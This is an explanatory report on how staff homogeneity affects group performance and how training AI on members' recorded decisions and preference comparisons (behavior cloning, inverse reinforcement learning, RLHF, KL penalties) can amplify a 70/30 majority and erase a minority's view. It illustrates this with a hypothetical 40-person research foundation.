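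In the 2021 revision, funds whose managers were complete political opposites earned about 1.8% a year more, after adjusting for risk, than funds whose managers had identical political scores. This figure compares two extremes, and only 64 funds were in the fully mixed group, against 1,043 in the uniform one. A more typical difference is about 0.3% a year, the figure in the paper's conclusion. The estimates imply roughly that difference between funds scoring 0 and 0.28 on a political difference scale from 0 to 1, and only a quarter of the observations exceed 0.28. Over 20 years, an extra 0.3% a year adds up to about 6%.

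The most convincing test compares the same manager's performance on different teams in the same month. Managers did better on politically mixed teams than on like-minded ones, so the result cannot come from better managers joining mixed teams. But fund companies decide who works together, and they may have formed mixed teams for reasons that also affected returns.

The measure of politics is rough because Evans and colleagues found donations for only 2,428 of the 12,387 managers and gave everyone else a neutral score of zero. Two managers who never donated therefore count as agreeing, even if their politics differ. This scoring probably obscures the benefit of mixed teams rather than creating it, since the estimated benefit grew when Evans and colleagues looked only at teams where at least half the managers had donated. The journal version, by Evans, Porras Prado and colleagues (2025), keeps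 the main finding that mixed teams did better.

Less correlated errors may not fully explain the benefit. Promotions and demotions tracked past performance more closely when managers worked with people of different politics. Evans and colleagues take this as a sign that managers with different politics monitor one another more. If they are right, part of the benefit comes from people working harder, which adding varied data to a model would not reproduce.

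The advantage was also weaker in states where the parties were further apart. The abstract's claim that polarization "undid" the benefits is too strong. With the paper's fullest adjustment for risk, the estimate fell by slightly less than half and remained positive, though only weakly significant, so friction seems to have offset only part of the gain.

Wikipedia editors also produce better work when their politics are mixed, according to *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (2019). Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated the politics of more than 600,000 contributors from how much each wrote for articles about American liberalism and American conservatism. They then compared the political mix of editors on some 232,000 pages with each page's quality, which a machine-learning model had rated on a six-step scale.

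In the 2017 preprint of the study by Shi and colleagues, a one-unit increase in political variance multiplies the odds of a higher quality rating for political articles by almost 19. But one unit is the largest variance possible on their scale, and the variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. An increase of 0.04 multiplies the odds by about 1.12 for political articles and by less than 1.03 for articles on social issues and science.

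The evidence is also less direct than for the funds. Editors choose what to work on, so good articles may attract a politically mixed group of editors rather than result from one. The measure of editors' politics would also count a liberal who mostly corrects pages about conservatism as a conservative. Among the 28 surveyed editors whose answers could be used to check the measure, it correlated at 0.35 with the party they said they supported.

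A shared way to settle disputes may help mixed groups succeed. On the discussion pages, editors in the most politically mixed groups discussed a narrower range of subjects, used a wider vocabulary and had longer debates with fewer toxic comments. They also cited Wikipedia's rules more often, especially those requiring a neutral point of view and forbidding original research. The foundation could likewise hire people who disagree about newcomers and still expect them all to follow the same review procedure.

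Venture capital is another case, though the similarity there is in background rather than views. In *The Cost of Friendship* (2016), Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan found that venture capitalists were more likely to invest together if they shared an ethnic background, a school or a former employer, and that these investments were less likely to succeed. Partnerships based on ability did better. People may therefore accept worse results to work with others like themselves. Similarly, Evans and colleagues found that the fund managers with the longest careers or the most money under their control tended to be on more uniform teams.

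### Strong cultures in stable and volatile industries

The best evidence in favor of similarity is about how steady a firm's performance is. In *The Strength of Corporate Culture and the Reliability of Firm Performance* (2002), the sociologist Jesper Sørensen studied large US firms using a survey in which managers had rated the strength of other firms' cultures. A culture is strong if people throughout the firm share its norms and hold them firmly. He then measured how much each firm's financial performance varied over time.

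Firms with strong cultures performed more reliably in stable industries, but this advantage disappeared in volatile ones. This is probably because people who share norms can act without checking with one another, which makes them good at refining what the firm already does. They are less likely to notice that an established practice has stopped working, or to have an alternative ready. James March's model of organizational learning is consistent with this, since organizations in it learn more when members are slow to adopt the shared beliefs.

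*Firm culture and performance*, a large study of varied firms, supports the first part of this explanation. The more intense a firm's culture, the better its people cooperated and coordinated. Working together well could easily matter more than a wider range of opinions in a payroll office or a blood bank, where the task rarely changes and mistakes are serious.

Sørensen's result needs two cautions when used as evidence about homogeneity. First, a firm can have a strong culture without a uniform staff, because people with very different backgrounds and politics can share norms, and one of those norms may be to challenge the boss. Second, firms with strong cultures may lose their advantage in volatile industries without doing worse there than firms with weak cultures.

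### When the cost comes after a change

Average performance may be the wrong measure if the main danger of similarity is slow adaptation. Suppose a uniform staff does 1% better than a varied one in an ordinary year but 15% worse in a year when its field changes, which happens one year in ten. In the long run, the uniform staff falls behind by 0.6% a year (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 15 = −0.6). But a three-year study has a 73% chance of including no such change, and would then show the uniform staff doing better.

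Most research on teams is poorly suited to detecting this kind of cost. Reinert and colleagues reviewed 172 studies and found that most had static designs and nearly half used short-term teams rather than established ones. Wallrich and colleagues found that a team's age made little difference to the effect of variety, but an old team in a stable industry may never have had to adapt.

The mutual funds provide the closest thing to a direct test. When investors put new money into a fund, its managers usually buy more of what they already own. Evans and colleagues found that politically mixed teams were more likely than uniform ones to add new holdings. Receiving new money is a change in circumstances, but it is much easier to deal with than discovering that an old strategy no longer works.

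Similarity might even speed up part of an organization's response to change. If a new field of research appears, a varied staff is more likely to include someone who recognizes its importance. But once a uniform staff has recognized it, they may agree to move the budget in a single meeting, while a varied staff might argue for a year. A useful study would separately measure how long organizations take to notice a change and how long they take to act on it.

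The average effects are small, so when homogeneity does almost no damage to a firm's results in ordinary years, its managers have no financial reason to hire differently. The staff can become steadily more alike without anyone seeing a problem in the accounts.

The foundation has even less warning than a firm because it decides for itself what counts as a successful grant, while a fund manager's results depend on the market. If the foundation's staff come to value long publication lists, they may judge projects by how many papers they produce. Established teams will usually do well on that measure, and the foundation's performance will appear to improve as the people who would have questioned it leave.

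## Learning from members' recorded decisions

A model trained on the foundation's decisions can preserve the view of the 12 officers who favor newcomers, depending on what the foundation's files contain and how the model turns what it has learned into recommendations.

### Copying the decisions

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavior cloning. Developers collect pairs, each consisting of a situation *x* and the action *a* that a person took in it. They then train a policy π(*a*|*x*), which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible, which means maximizing

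Σ log π(*a*|*x*)

where the sum runs over all the recorded decisions.

Suppose the foundation assigned 100 close contests between an established team and a newcomer to individual officers at random. Since 28 of the 40 staff favor established teams, those teams won about 70. If nothing else in the files distinguishes the contests, the model learns only the probability *q* that the established team wins. Training maximizes 70 log *q* + 30 log(1 − *q*), which peaks at *q* = 0.7, so accurate copying preserves the staff's 70/30 split. A model that was 99% sure of the established team would fit the files much worse (a log-likelihood of −139 against −61, in natural logarithms) because it would assign only 1% probability to each of the 30 decisions for newcomers.

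The technical team still has to decide how to turn the learned probability of 0.7 into recommendations. Drawing recommendations at random with the learned probabilities keeps the 70/30 split, while always recommending the more common choice turns it into 100/0. There are settings in between, such as squaring both probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one, which turns 70/30 into about 84/16.

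Few funders would choose to draw at random, because two identical proposals could get opposite recommendations and the system would copy officers' careless mistakes as often as officers made them. Always taking the most common choice is consistent and often more accurate on factual questions, but it hides the minority's view. The foundation could avoid both problems by showing officers the 0.7 and letting them decide.

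The minority's view can also be lost before training begins. If a random panel of three decides each contest and the foundation records only the verdict, established teams win about 79% of the time. If all 40 staff vote, established teams always win, and no training method can recover the view of the other 12 from the verdicts. Storing each officer's vote costs almost nothing and would keep that view in the data.

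Behavior cloning assumes that people's actions are worth repeating, that new cases will resemble old ones, and that the files contain the facts people acted on, but it assumes nothing about why people act as they do. The third assumption often fails. If an officer rejects a newcomer's plan after a worrying phone call that nobody wrote down, the model will connect the rejection with something in the file, such as a short publication list.

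### Inferring the goals behind them

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same files to estimate what the officers were trying to achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers specify a reward, a score for how good each result is, and the system learns to act in ways that earn a high score. The inverse method starts with the actions and infers a reward that would make them sensible.

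This requires an assumption about how people turn goals into actions. A common one is that people usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close:

P(*a*) ∝ exp(β*R*(*a*))

Here *R*(*a*) is the reward for action *a*, and β measures how reliably people choose the better option. They choose at random when β is zero and almost never make a mistake when it is very large. A 70/30 split between two options implies that β times the difference in reward is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

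The split determines only this product. Staff who care a great deal about established teams but choose erratically would produce 0.85, and so would staff who care only slightly but choose consistently. The foundation's actual staff also produce 0.85, because 28 people reliably choose the established team and 12 reliably choose the other. A system that assumes a single decision-maker treats the choices of the 12 as that person's mistakes. It then maximizes the inferred reward, so the established team wins every close contest.

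With behavior cloning, the team could still have kept the minority's share by changing how the model makes recommendations, but here the method has already treated the minority's view as error. Inferring a separate reward for each officer would avoid this, but the foundation would then have to combine 40 rewards into one.

Inverse reinforcement learning makes stronger assumptions than copying does, but it can cope better with cases unlike any in the files if it has inferred the officers' goals correctly.

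### When a habit or a rule looks like a value

Many different rewards can explain the same behavior. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes every action equally sensible. Developers must therefore make assumptions about which explanations are plausible, and a wrong assumption can lead the AI to mistake an accident of circumstances for a goal.

Suppose the officers have no preference between established teams and newcomers, but the foundation's insurer caps newcomers' share of the grants at 30%. The files show the same 70/30 split as before. A system that does not account for the insurer's rule will again infer an advantage of 0.85 for established teams.

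Habits can have the same effect. Perhaps officers read proposals in the order they arrive, and the money runs out before they reach the end of the pile. Established teams have grant offices that submit early, so they win more often even though nobody meant to favor them.

A model that only copies decisions would also continue the pattern after the insurer dropped its rule. An inferred goal could do more damage because the foundation can apply it to other tasks. If the foundation used that goal to rank job candidates or choose partner universities, an old insurance condition would influence decisions unrelated to insurance, and the foundation would have entrenched a value that none of its members holds.

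The remedy is to record constraints alongside decisions and to look for periods when those constraints did not apply. If newcomers won half of the close contests in the year before the insurer imposed its limit, the limit explains the 70/30 split better than the officers' values do.

### Rejections that nobody can check

Neither method solves the problem that a funder sees results only from projects that somebody funded. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the outcome a model learns to predict. According to Nature, the la Caixa foundation funded 34 of 714 proposals in its 2025 round, so it can observe the results of its own grants for fewer than 5% of the proposals.

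Suppose the 40-person foundation receives 100 proposals from established teams and 100 from newcomers. It funds 60 proposals from established teams, of which 30 succeed, and 10 from newcomers, of which 7 succeed. A model that predicts whether a proposal will both win funding and succeed gives established teams a 30% chance and newcomers 7%. If the technical team counts only funded projects, the success rates are 50% and 70%, which reverses the ranking.

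The second comparison is better, but the ten funded newcomers may have been exceptional. The success rate for all 100 newcomers could be anywhere from 7%, if all 90 rejected newcomers would have failed, to 97%, if they all would have succeeded. Narrowing that range from the files requires an assumption about how the rejected proposals compare with the funded ones.

Testing an AI against past decisions also cannot show whether those decisions were right. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a test on more than 200 applications in which AI matched generalist reviewers at spotting the proposals that the organization funded. The AI would have shortlisted slightly different projects. The organization accepts that the AI may have spotted something the reviewers missed, but the test cannot show whether it did. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues cite a more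 pessimistic view, that a high correlation with past reviews may mean an algorithm is just replicating the reviewers' biases. Readability scores, for instance, could count against applicants who are not native English speakers.

One partial solution is to track what happens to rejected applicants elsewhere. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment, followed applicants' later employment and found that an AI assessment predicted it substantially better than human recruiters did. A research funder could check whether the projects it rejected were funded elsewhere. But other employers and funders may share the institution's prejudices, so their decisions are an imperfect check.

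### How inconsistent decisions can help

A model that learns from people's past decisions can sometimes learn that those people were wrong, provided that they were inconsistent. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) works out how inconsistent they need to be.

Applied to the foundation, the argument goes as follows. Newcomers' projects succeed with probability *p*₁ and established teams' projects with a lower probability *p*₀. Officers nevertheless choose the newcomer in only a fraction *q* of close contests. The technical team, like the engineers in Cowgill's theory, trains a model to predict whether a proposal wins funding and succeeds, without distinguishing rejections from failures. The model's score is then *qp*₁ for newcomers and (1 − *q*)*p*₀ for established teams. If it always recommends the higher score, it recommends newcomers only when

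*p*₁/*p*₀ > (1 − *q*)/*q*

Suppose newcomers succeed 60% of the time and established teams 40%. If 12 of 40 officers favor newcomers, *q* is 0.3, and the scores are 0.18 for newcomers and 0.28 for established teams. The model always recommends the established team, and the foundation's success rate falls from 46% to 40% because it no longer funds any newcomers. If 18 officers had favored newcomers, the scores would have been 0.27 and 0.22. The model would always have recommended the newcomer, and the success rate would have risen from 49% to 60%.

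Cowgill calls the inconsistency noise. It can come from one person's changing moods or from differences between people who are assigned cases at random. At the foundation, the noise comes from the 12 members who disagree with the majority. Their decisions give newcomers a trial that the majority would never have offered, and the majority benefits from this even if it considers the 12 mistaken.

| Officers who favor newcomers | How many times as often newcomers must succeed before the model recommends them |
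|---|---|
| 18 of 40 | 1.2 |
| 12 of 40 | 2.3 |
| 7 of 40 | 4.7 |
| 4 of 40 | 9 |
| None | The model never recommends them |

When the foundation's split moves from 28 and 12 to 33 and 7, newcomers need about twice the advantage they needed before. Losing dissenters, as in the earlier turnover calculation, therefore also makes it harder for a model to correct the staff's mistakes.

Much of this barrier comes from counting rejected proposals as failures, which a foundation can avoid. If the team records which proposals won funding, it can compare success rates among funded projects. With enough cases, it could find that newcomers succeed 60% of the time and other applicants 40%, even if officers rarely choose newcomers. But the officers' inconsistency must be unrelated to quality, as Cowgill's argument also requires. If officers funded only newcomers who had impressed them in person, the 60%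 would overstate how well other newcomers would do.

Noise in funding decisions also cannot fix a biased measure of success. Cowgill extends the theory to evaluators who undervalue one group's achievements. If newcomers succeed 60% of the time and other applicants 40%, a foundation that undervalued newcomers' successes by more than a third would hide their advantage from the model, even if officers had chosen whom to fund by tossing a coin. Measuring success by counting papers could easily have this effect if newcomers publish less from equally good work.

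The theory implies that a close fit to past decisions can mislead developers when they choose data and judge models. A model fits best when people are consistently biased, but then it can only copy them. Its fit looks worse in the cases where it could reduce the bias. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) adds that experts' decisions may make poor training data if the experts are too consistent. The foundation might therefore train a model on its most experienced officers' decisions, take the close fit as a sign of success, and get a model that repeats their errors without the occasional lapse that used to let a newcomer through.

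### Evidence from hiring

The best-known failure is an experimental resume-rating tool that Amazon abandoned, according to a 2018 Reuters report. The tool had learned from a decade of resumes, most of them from men, and it marked down resumes containing the word "women's." This is good evidence that a model can learn a prejudice that nobody programmed into it. It does not show that using the tool would have made hiring more biased, because that would require comparing the tool with Amazon's recruiters.

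Cowgill made that kind of comparison in a field experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained a model on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would receive a job offer. Offers depended on later interviews as well as the screeners' choices, so the model learned from more than the screeners' habits. It then scored about 40,000 new applications and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of these went straight to interview, while the company's screeners handled the rest as usual. Neither the candidates nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

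The most informative candidates are the roughly 30% of the 800 whom the model selected but the screeners would have rejected. Of those interviewed, 37% received an offer. They were 14% more likely to get one than candidates whom both the model and the screeners would have chosen, and 18% more likely to accept it. Those who joined were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The gains came largely from unconventional candidates, including people from less elite colleges and people without a referral or previous experience.

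So training on past decisions does not always reproduce the biases in them. The evidence for why the model did better is weaker. Cowgill reports that the largest gains came from candidates whom screeners had treated inconsistently, as the theory predicts, but the 2020 draft leaves its section on the role of noise blank. The productivity measure, lines of code added and deleted, is also crude, although the company reviews all new code, which makes padding less likely.

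A more basic reason for caution in applying the result to entrenchment is that the interviewers were current employees. They rated the model's candidates higher on "cultural fit" and leadership than those the screeners had picked, but no higher on general aptitude. The company had found people with unusual resumes who suited its existing staff particularly well. Because the experiment did not measure values, it cannot rule out that the workforce would become more varied in education and career history while its values stayed the same or even narrowed.

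When the screeners judged the model's candidates without knowing its choice, they approved 60% of those who had not withdrawn. When they knew the model had recommended an interview, they approved 85%. An employer that later trained on those approvals would partly be training on the model's own recommendations.

### The vendor's values

Cowgill's company trained its model on its own applications. An institution that builds a system today may instead start from a vendor's general-purpose language model, which already has leanings. Broestl, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intra-firm LLM Alignment Strategies in Business Contexts*, call these leanings perspectives, meaning dispositions to answer in line with particular social, political, ethical or cultural biases. They trace these perspectives mainly to the vendor's training text and its goals in refining the model. In many cases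 the firm has little control over the model's perspective and may not know what it is, and sometimes the vendor doesn't know either.

Broestl and colleagues offer an argument without measurements, but there is experimental evidence of such leanings. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a large randomized experiment in which leading models favored female candidates and disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. An employer that used one of these models would import that pattern regardless of its own staff's past decisions.

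*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) tested how closely vendors' models match the decisions of particular organizations. Weller and Barkett used a set of past cases to estimate how much weight an organization gave to each fact, then compared those weights with the ones implied by a model's decisions on the same cases. A similarity score of 1 means the same pattern of weights, 0 means no relation and −1 means the opposite pattern.

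The first experiment tested ten models on 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights about the right to a fair trial. The scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, and neither a model's price nor its results on general benchmarks predicted its score. Instructions describing the court's weights greatly improved some of the lowest scores. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, rose from −0.06 to about 0.63. These scores cover only the part of the court's reasoning that a simple list of 45 features can capture.

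The second test used a German dataset on consumer credit. Five models rated the same 600 applicants, half of whom were good risks according to the data. The share rated as good ranged from 5.5% to 68%, depending on the model. All five were close to guessing, with 44% to 54% of their answers correct. A simple statistical model fitted to the data got 71.5% right.

When Weller and Barkett gave the five models the weights they had estimated for the lender, the models relied more on facts such as the applicant's checking account. But the models gave no more weight to sex and marital status than before, and four of them gave less weight to whether the applicant was a foreign worker.

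Weller and Barkett suggest that the vendors' safety training may have stopped the models from adopting a discriminatory policy, but they cannot rule out that the models struggle to follow an unfamiliar one. The data are also hard to treat as a lender's judgments, because the "good" and "bad" labels in the original dataset appear to record whether borrowers kept to their loan contracts, not what a credit officer thought of them. If so, the test provides less evidence about copying an institution's values than the court cases do.

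In both tests, the models received instructions rather than further training. Fine-tuning, or continuing a model's training on new examples, might bring them closer to an organization's values. Foster and Rawski, in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, tried this in a simulated company. They first measured how a model traded off the interests of shareholders, employees, consumers and society without guidance, then fine-tuned it towards weights they had chosen. Its decisions became more consistent and closer to those weights. Their method needs somebody to write the weights down, so it leaves out values that members hold only implicitly.

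A vendor's leanings may dilute the values of the foundation's 28-person majority, or reinforce them if the vendor's model also associates long publication lists with quality. Those leanings can also change without anyone at the foundation deciding to change them, since the vendor may replace the underlying model with a newer version. If the foundation's recommendations shift, it would need to test the old and new versions on the same proposals to find out whether its own staff or the vendor caused the change.

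### Staff who do not want to be recorded

A firm can fine-tune a vendor's model on company data or guidelines to bring it closer to the firm's own values, an approach Broestl and colleagues call a supportive strategy. They warn that the resulting assistant may reinforce the goals of the firm's leaders even when those goals are ethically flawed. The strategy may also depend on staff letting the firm use records of their work.

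Meta's plan to train AI agents on its employees' mouse movements and keystrokes met strong opposition. A spokesperson told Paul and Horwitz (2026) that Meta would not use the data to assess anyone's performance. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that employees at first could not opt out, and that more than 1,800 signed a petition to end the program. They worried that it would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared it would help replace them. In June Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks. It then halted the program after an engineer found that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations.

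By mid-September the program was still suspended, and Meta had not said whether it had used the data to train any model. It had indicated that participation would be optional if the program returned. Optional participation would be fairer to employees, but it would further narrow the group the system learns from, because those who trust the company's leaders are probably more likely to agree. If the 40-person foundation asked for volunteers and got 25 of the 28 who favor established teams but only 6 of the 12 who favor newcomers, the majority's share of the people in the training data would rise from 70% to 81% before training began.

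## Combining members' preferences into one objective

The foundation can ask all 40 of its staff to compare pairs of proposals, rather than rely on old files, and store every answer with a name attached. This preserves individual views that a panel's verdict would hide. But the staff still split 28 to 12, and the usual training methods need a single score for each output, so some step has to combine the 40 opinions into one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats that step as an election, with the comparisons as votes and the training method as the voting rule. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, can then show which rule developers have adopted, often without meaning to.

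### From comparisons to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form of preference learning. People compare pairs of outputs, developers fit a reward model that scores each output, and further training makes the system more likely to produce high-scoring outputs.

Fitting the scores requires an assumption about how people choose. Under the standard one, the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that people pick output *y* over output *z* depends only on the difference between their rewards:

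P(*y* beats *z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))))

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a reward difference of 0.85 gives the higher-reward option a 70% chance. Developers choose the rewards that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. This method suits judges who agree about what is good but sometimes make mistakes. At the foundation, it treats the 12 members' choices as mistakes, as inverse reinforcement learning did when it assumed a single decision-maker.

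In the last step, developers look for the policy π that maximizes

average reward − *b* × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved away from it. The penalty weight *b* sets the price of moving. Without a penalty, the policy could drift towards strange outputs that the reward model happens to overrate. A popular shortcut called direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model but aims at the same objective.

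### A Borda count in disguise

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what this procedure does when people's judgments depend on hidden context, meaning something the reward model cannot see. At the foundation, the hidden context is which officer made the comparison. The paper proves that the fitted rewards rank the options by Borda count, which is the average rate at which an option wins against the others.

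The fitted reward model ranks options in the same order as their actual average win rates. In the best possible fit, each option's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. If the prediction were too low, raising that option's reward would improve the fit. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate against the same opponents, so the two rankings must match. This proof assumes unlimited comparisons, drawn evenly from all pairs, and a reward model that can give each option any score.

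Suppose the foundation has one grant left. It can fund an established team, give a newcomer a small pilot grant, or give the newcomer a full grant. The 28 rank the options in that order. The 12 put the pilot grant first, the full grant second and the established team last. The established team beats each alternative 28 to 12, so its Borda count is 0.70. The pilot grant averages 0.65, because 30% of members prefer it to the established team and all members prefer it to the full grant.

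Now somebody adds a second version of the full grant, with different paperwork, that the staff like exactly as much as the first.

| Option | Borda count with three options | Borda count with the duplicate added |
|---|---|---|
| Established team | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Pilot grant for the newcomer | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Full grant for the newcomer | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Duplicate of the full grant | – | 0.27 |

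The pilot grant now comes first, although 28 of the 40 staff still prefer the established team and nobody has changed their mind. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that a Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other head to head. Near-duplicates are common when a language model writes the options, because it tends to paraphrase the same answer many times. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to options that resemble many others, but somebody still has to decide which options count as similar.

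So standard preference learning can select the minority's first choice over the majority's, as it does here, because a Borda count rewards options that few people rank low. This can help a compromise win, but it can also favor bland proposals over ones that some officers love and others hate.

The rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 28 realize what is happening, they can pretend to like the pilot grant least. Its count then falls to 0.30, and the established team wins again. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive, which may be stronger inside an institution than among hired raters because the model will affect the foundation's own staff.

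Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns from its users' preferences. Most of the users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot stops mentioning the grants. This slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the few who needed the information. No method can reliably recover such differences in intensity from pooled comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each voter for two comparisons instead of one can, under some conditions, reveal what kinds of voters there are and how many of each. The foundation could do this with little extra effort, provided that it keeps each officer's answers together.

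Many developers discard information even earlier. According to Halpern and colleagues, they often take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model and ignore the minority votes as noise. The reward model is then trained as if a 28-to-12 vote had been 40 to 0.

### How a 70% majority becomes 99.98%

Even if the foundation keeps every vote and the reward model fits perfectly, the policy can still lose the minority's view. In the extreme case, which *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls "preference collapse", the model virtually ignores a minority preference.

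For each output *y*, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty satisfies

*r*(*y*) − *b* ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) = constant

because otherwise shifting a little probability from one output to another would improve the total. Rearranging gives π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)e^(*r*(*y*)/*b*). With two options, the constant cancels. If a share *p* of the staff prefers the first option, the Bradley-Terry model makes the difference in reward ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and therefore

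policy's odds = starting odds × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/*b*)

With *p* = 0.7, the staff's odds of choosing the established team are 7 to 3, or 2.33. If the starting model favors neither team and *b* = 1, the policy recommends the established team 70% of the time, as the staff would. Halving *b* squares the odds to 5.4, so the policy recommends the established team 84% of the time. At *b* = 0.1, a common setting, the odds are raised to the tenth power, and the policy recommends the newcomer about once in 5,000 times.

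| Penalty weight *b* | Established team's share, even start | Established team's share, 70/30 start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.99% |

The last column applies if the foundation first trains the model to copy past decisions (behavior cloning) and then refines it with comparisons, as developers usually do. Even at *b* = 1, the result is 84% because the majority's preference counts twice, once in the starting model and once in the reward. If the staff had already shifted to a 33 to 7 split, the same two steps would give established teams 96%.

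Xiao and colleagues show that the starting model's leanings distort the result even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, and that replacing KL with other common measures of distance does not help. In their experiments with two small language models, the starting model often gave one of two responses nearly all the probability, while the reward model was much less certain. But a language model gives a long text a much lower probability than a short one, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, so the imbalance may reflect the lengths of the responses rather than the views in them.

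The formula also describes a policy trained until it can improve no further, but developers usually stop sooner. This leaves the policy closer to its starting point and makes the collapse less severe, but it doesn't change the training objective.

Some amplification may be welcome for factual questions, but the formula applies equally to errors and to values.

Once training has amplified the majority, the policy's own probability is no longer a good guide to how divided the staff are. A program officer who saw 99.98% would assume near-unanimity. The reward model still contains the 70%, so the foundation should keep it and show officers its estimate instead. If the foundation also keeps the original comparisons, it can later fit a new policy under a different rule. Discarding them makes the first rule harder to reverse, which is a small form of entrenchment.

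### Measured losses of variety

Post-training is everything developers do to a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. There is good evidence that it narrows the range of what models produce, but preference learning accounts for only part of the effect.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much answers differed in meaning at each training stage of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. The study sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks.

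| Version of Olmo 3 | Change from imitating example answers | Change from preference learning | Change from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | – | 93% |

The largest losses came from imitation. The Think version learned from the answers of two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute its sharp early drop to that narrow source. For the foundation, this suggests that whose examples a model copies can matter as much as how developers later combine preferences.

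Variety fell especially sharply on prompts about contested values, with the Think version losing 78% of its variety on one such set. Its answers to that set still often contradicted one another, so it may have kept several positions while expressing them in similar ways, or it may just be incoherent. On some tasks, the wording of answers became more varied even as their meanings converged, so a foundation that skims its model's assessments could easily mistake varied wording for a range of views.

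Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% remained on a programming test. Post-training also improved quality. In creative writing, judges preferred the post-trained models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research by Sorensen and colleagues in which models' answers had about 50% less entropy, a measure of spread, after post-training than before. The models' earlier answers were also closer to the distribution of human answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues had 25 people judge each of many responses to open-ended requests. Reward models matched the human ratings less well where the judges' preferences diverged, even when the responses were of similar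 overall quality. Reward models therefore seem least reliable on questions that divide an institution's members, where the institution most needs to know about the disagreement.

The best-known claim of Jiang and colleagues, that different companies' models all converge on the same ideas, has weaker support. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated texts score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that answers to one request naturally resemble each other. They found that even answers expressing different ideas typically had a similarity of about 0.7. Pairs of answers in the original data still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as those answers did, so some convergence remains. But neither team reports a human baseline.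 Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small pilot set of answers from people online but set it aside because they suspected that language models had written most of them. People might converge on some of the same ideas, since most of the models' metaphors for time involved a river, a comparison people have made since antiquity.

The judges themselves contribute to the narrowing. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that people comparing texts systematically favor familiar ones. Officers who have read hundreds of successful proposals may likewise prefer proposals that sound like those, even if they have no view about newcomers.

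### What a better prompt can recover

Prompting is an attractive remedy because it is inexpensive and requires no retraining. Zhang and colleagues propose asking a model for several answers along with a probability for each. However, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the prompt on 15 models, including one that told the model to avoid what most language models would write. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be due to chance.

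To recover a particular view rather than get more variety, the foundation could tell its model to assess a proposal as someone who favors newcomers would. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether such instructions still work after one-sided training. They trained copies of three models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism, using everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers. They then tested the models on new dilemmas, both without guidance and with explicit instructions to follow one side.

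When Dierking and colleagues trained the models on example answers, the models soon gave the favored side's answer to nearly every new question. With more training, they also stopped following instructions to take the other side. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify the other side's answer. A model in this state cannot stand in for an absent dissenter, however carefully an officer words the request.

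The loss was reversible. Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the most affected versions of one model only to recognize which answer belonged to which side. Success at following instructions rose from near zero to over 90%, while the model mostly kept its trained default. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports another partial repair. Restoring some of a model's layers to their state before post-training brought back variety and worked well alongside prompting.

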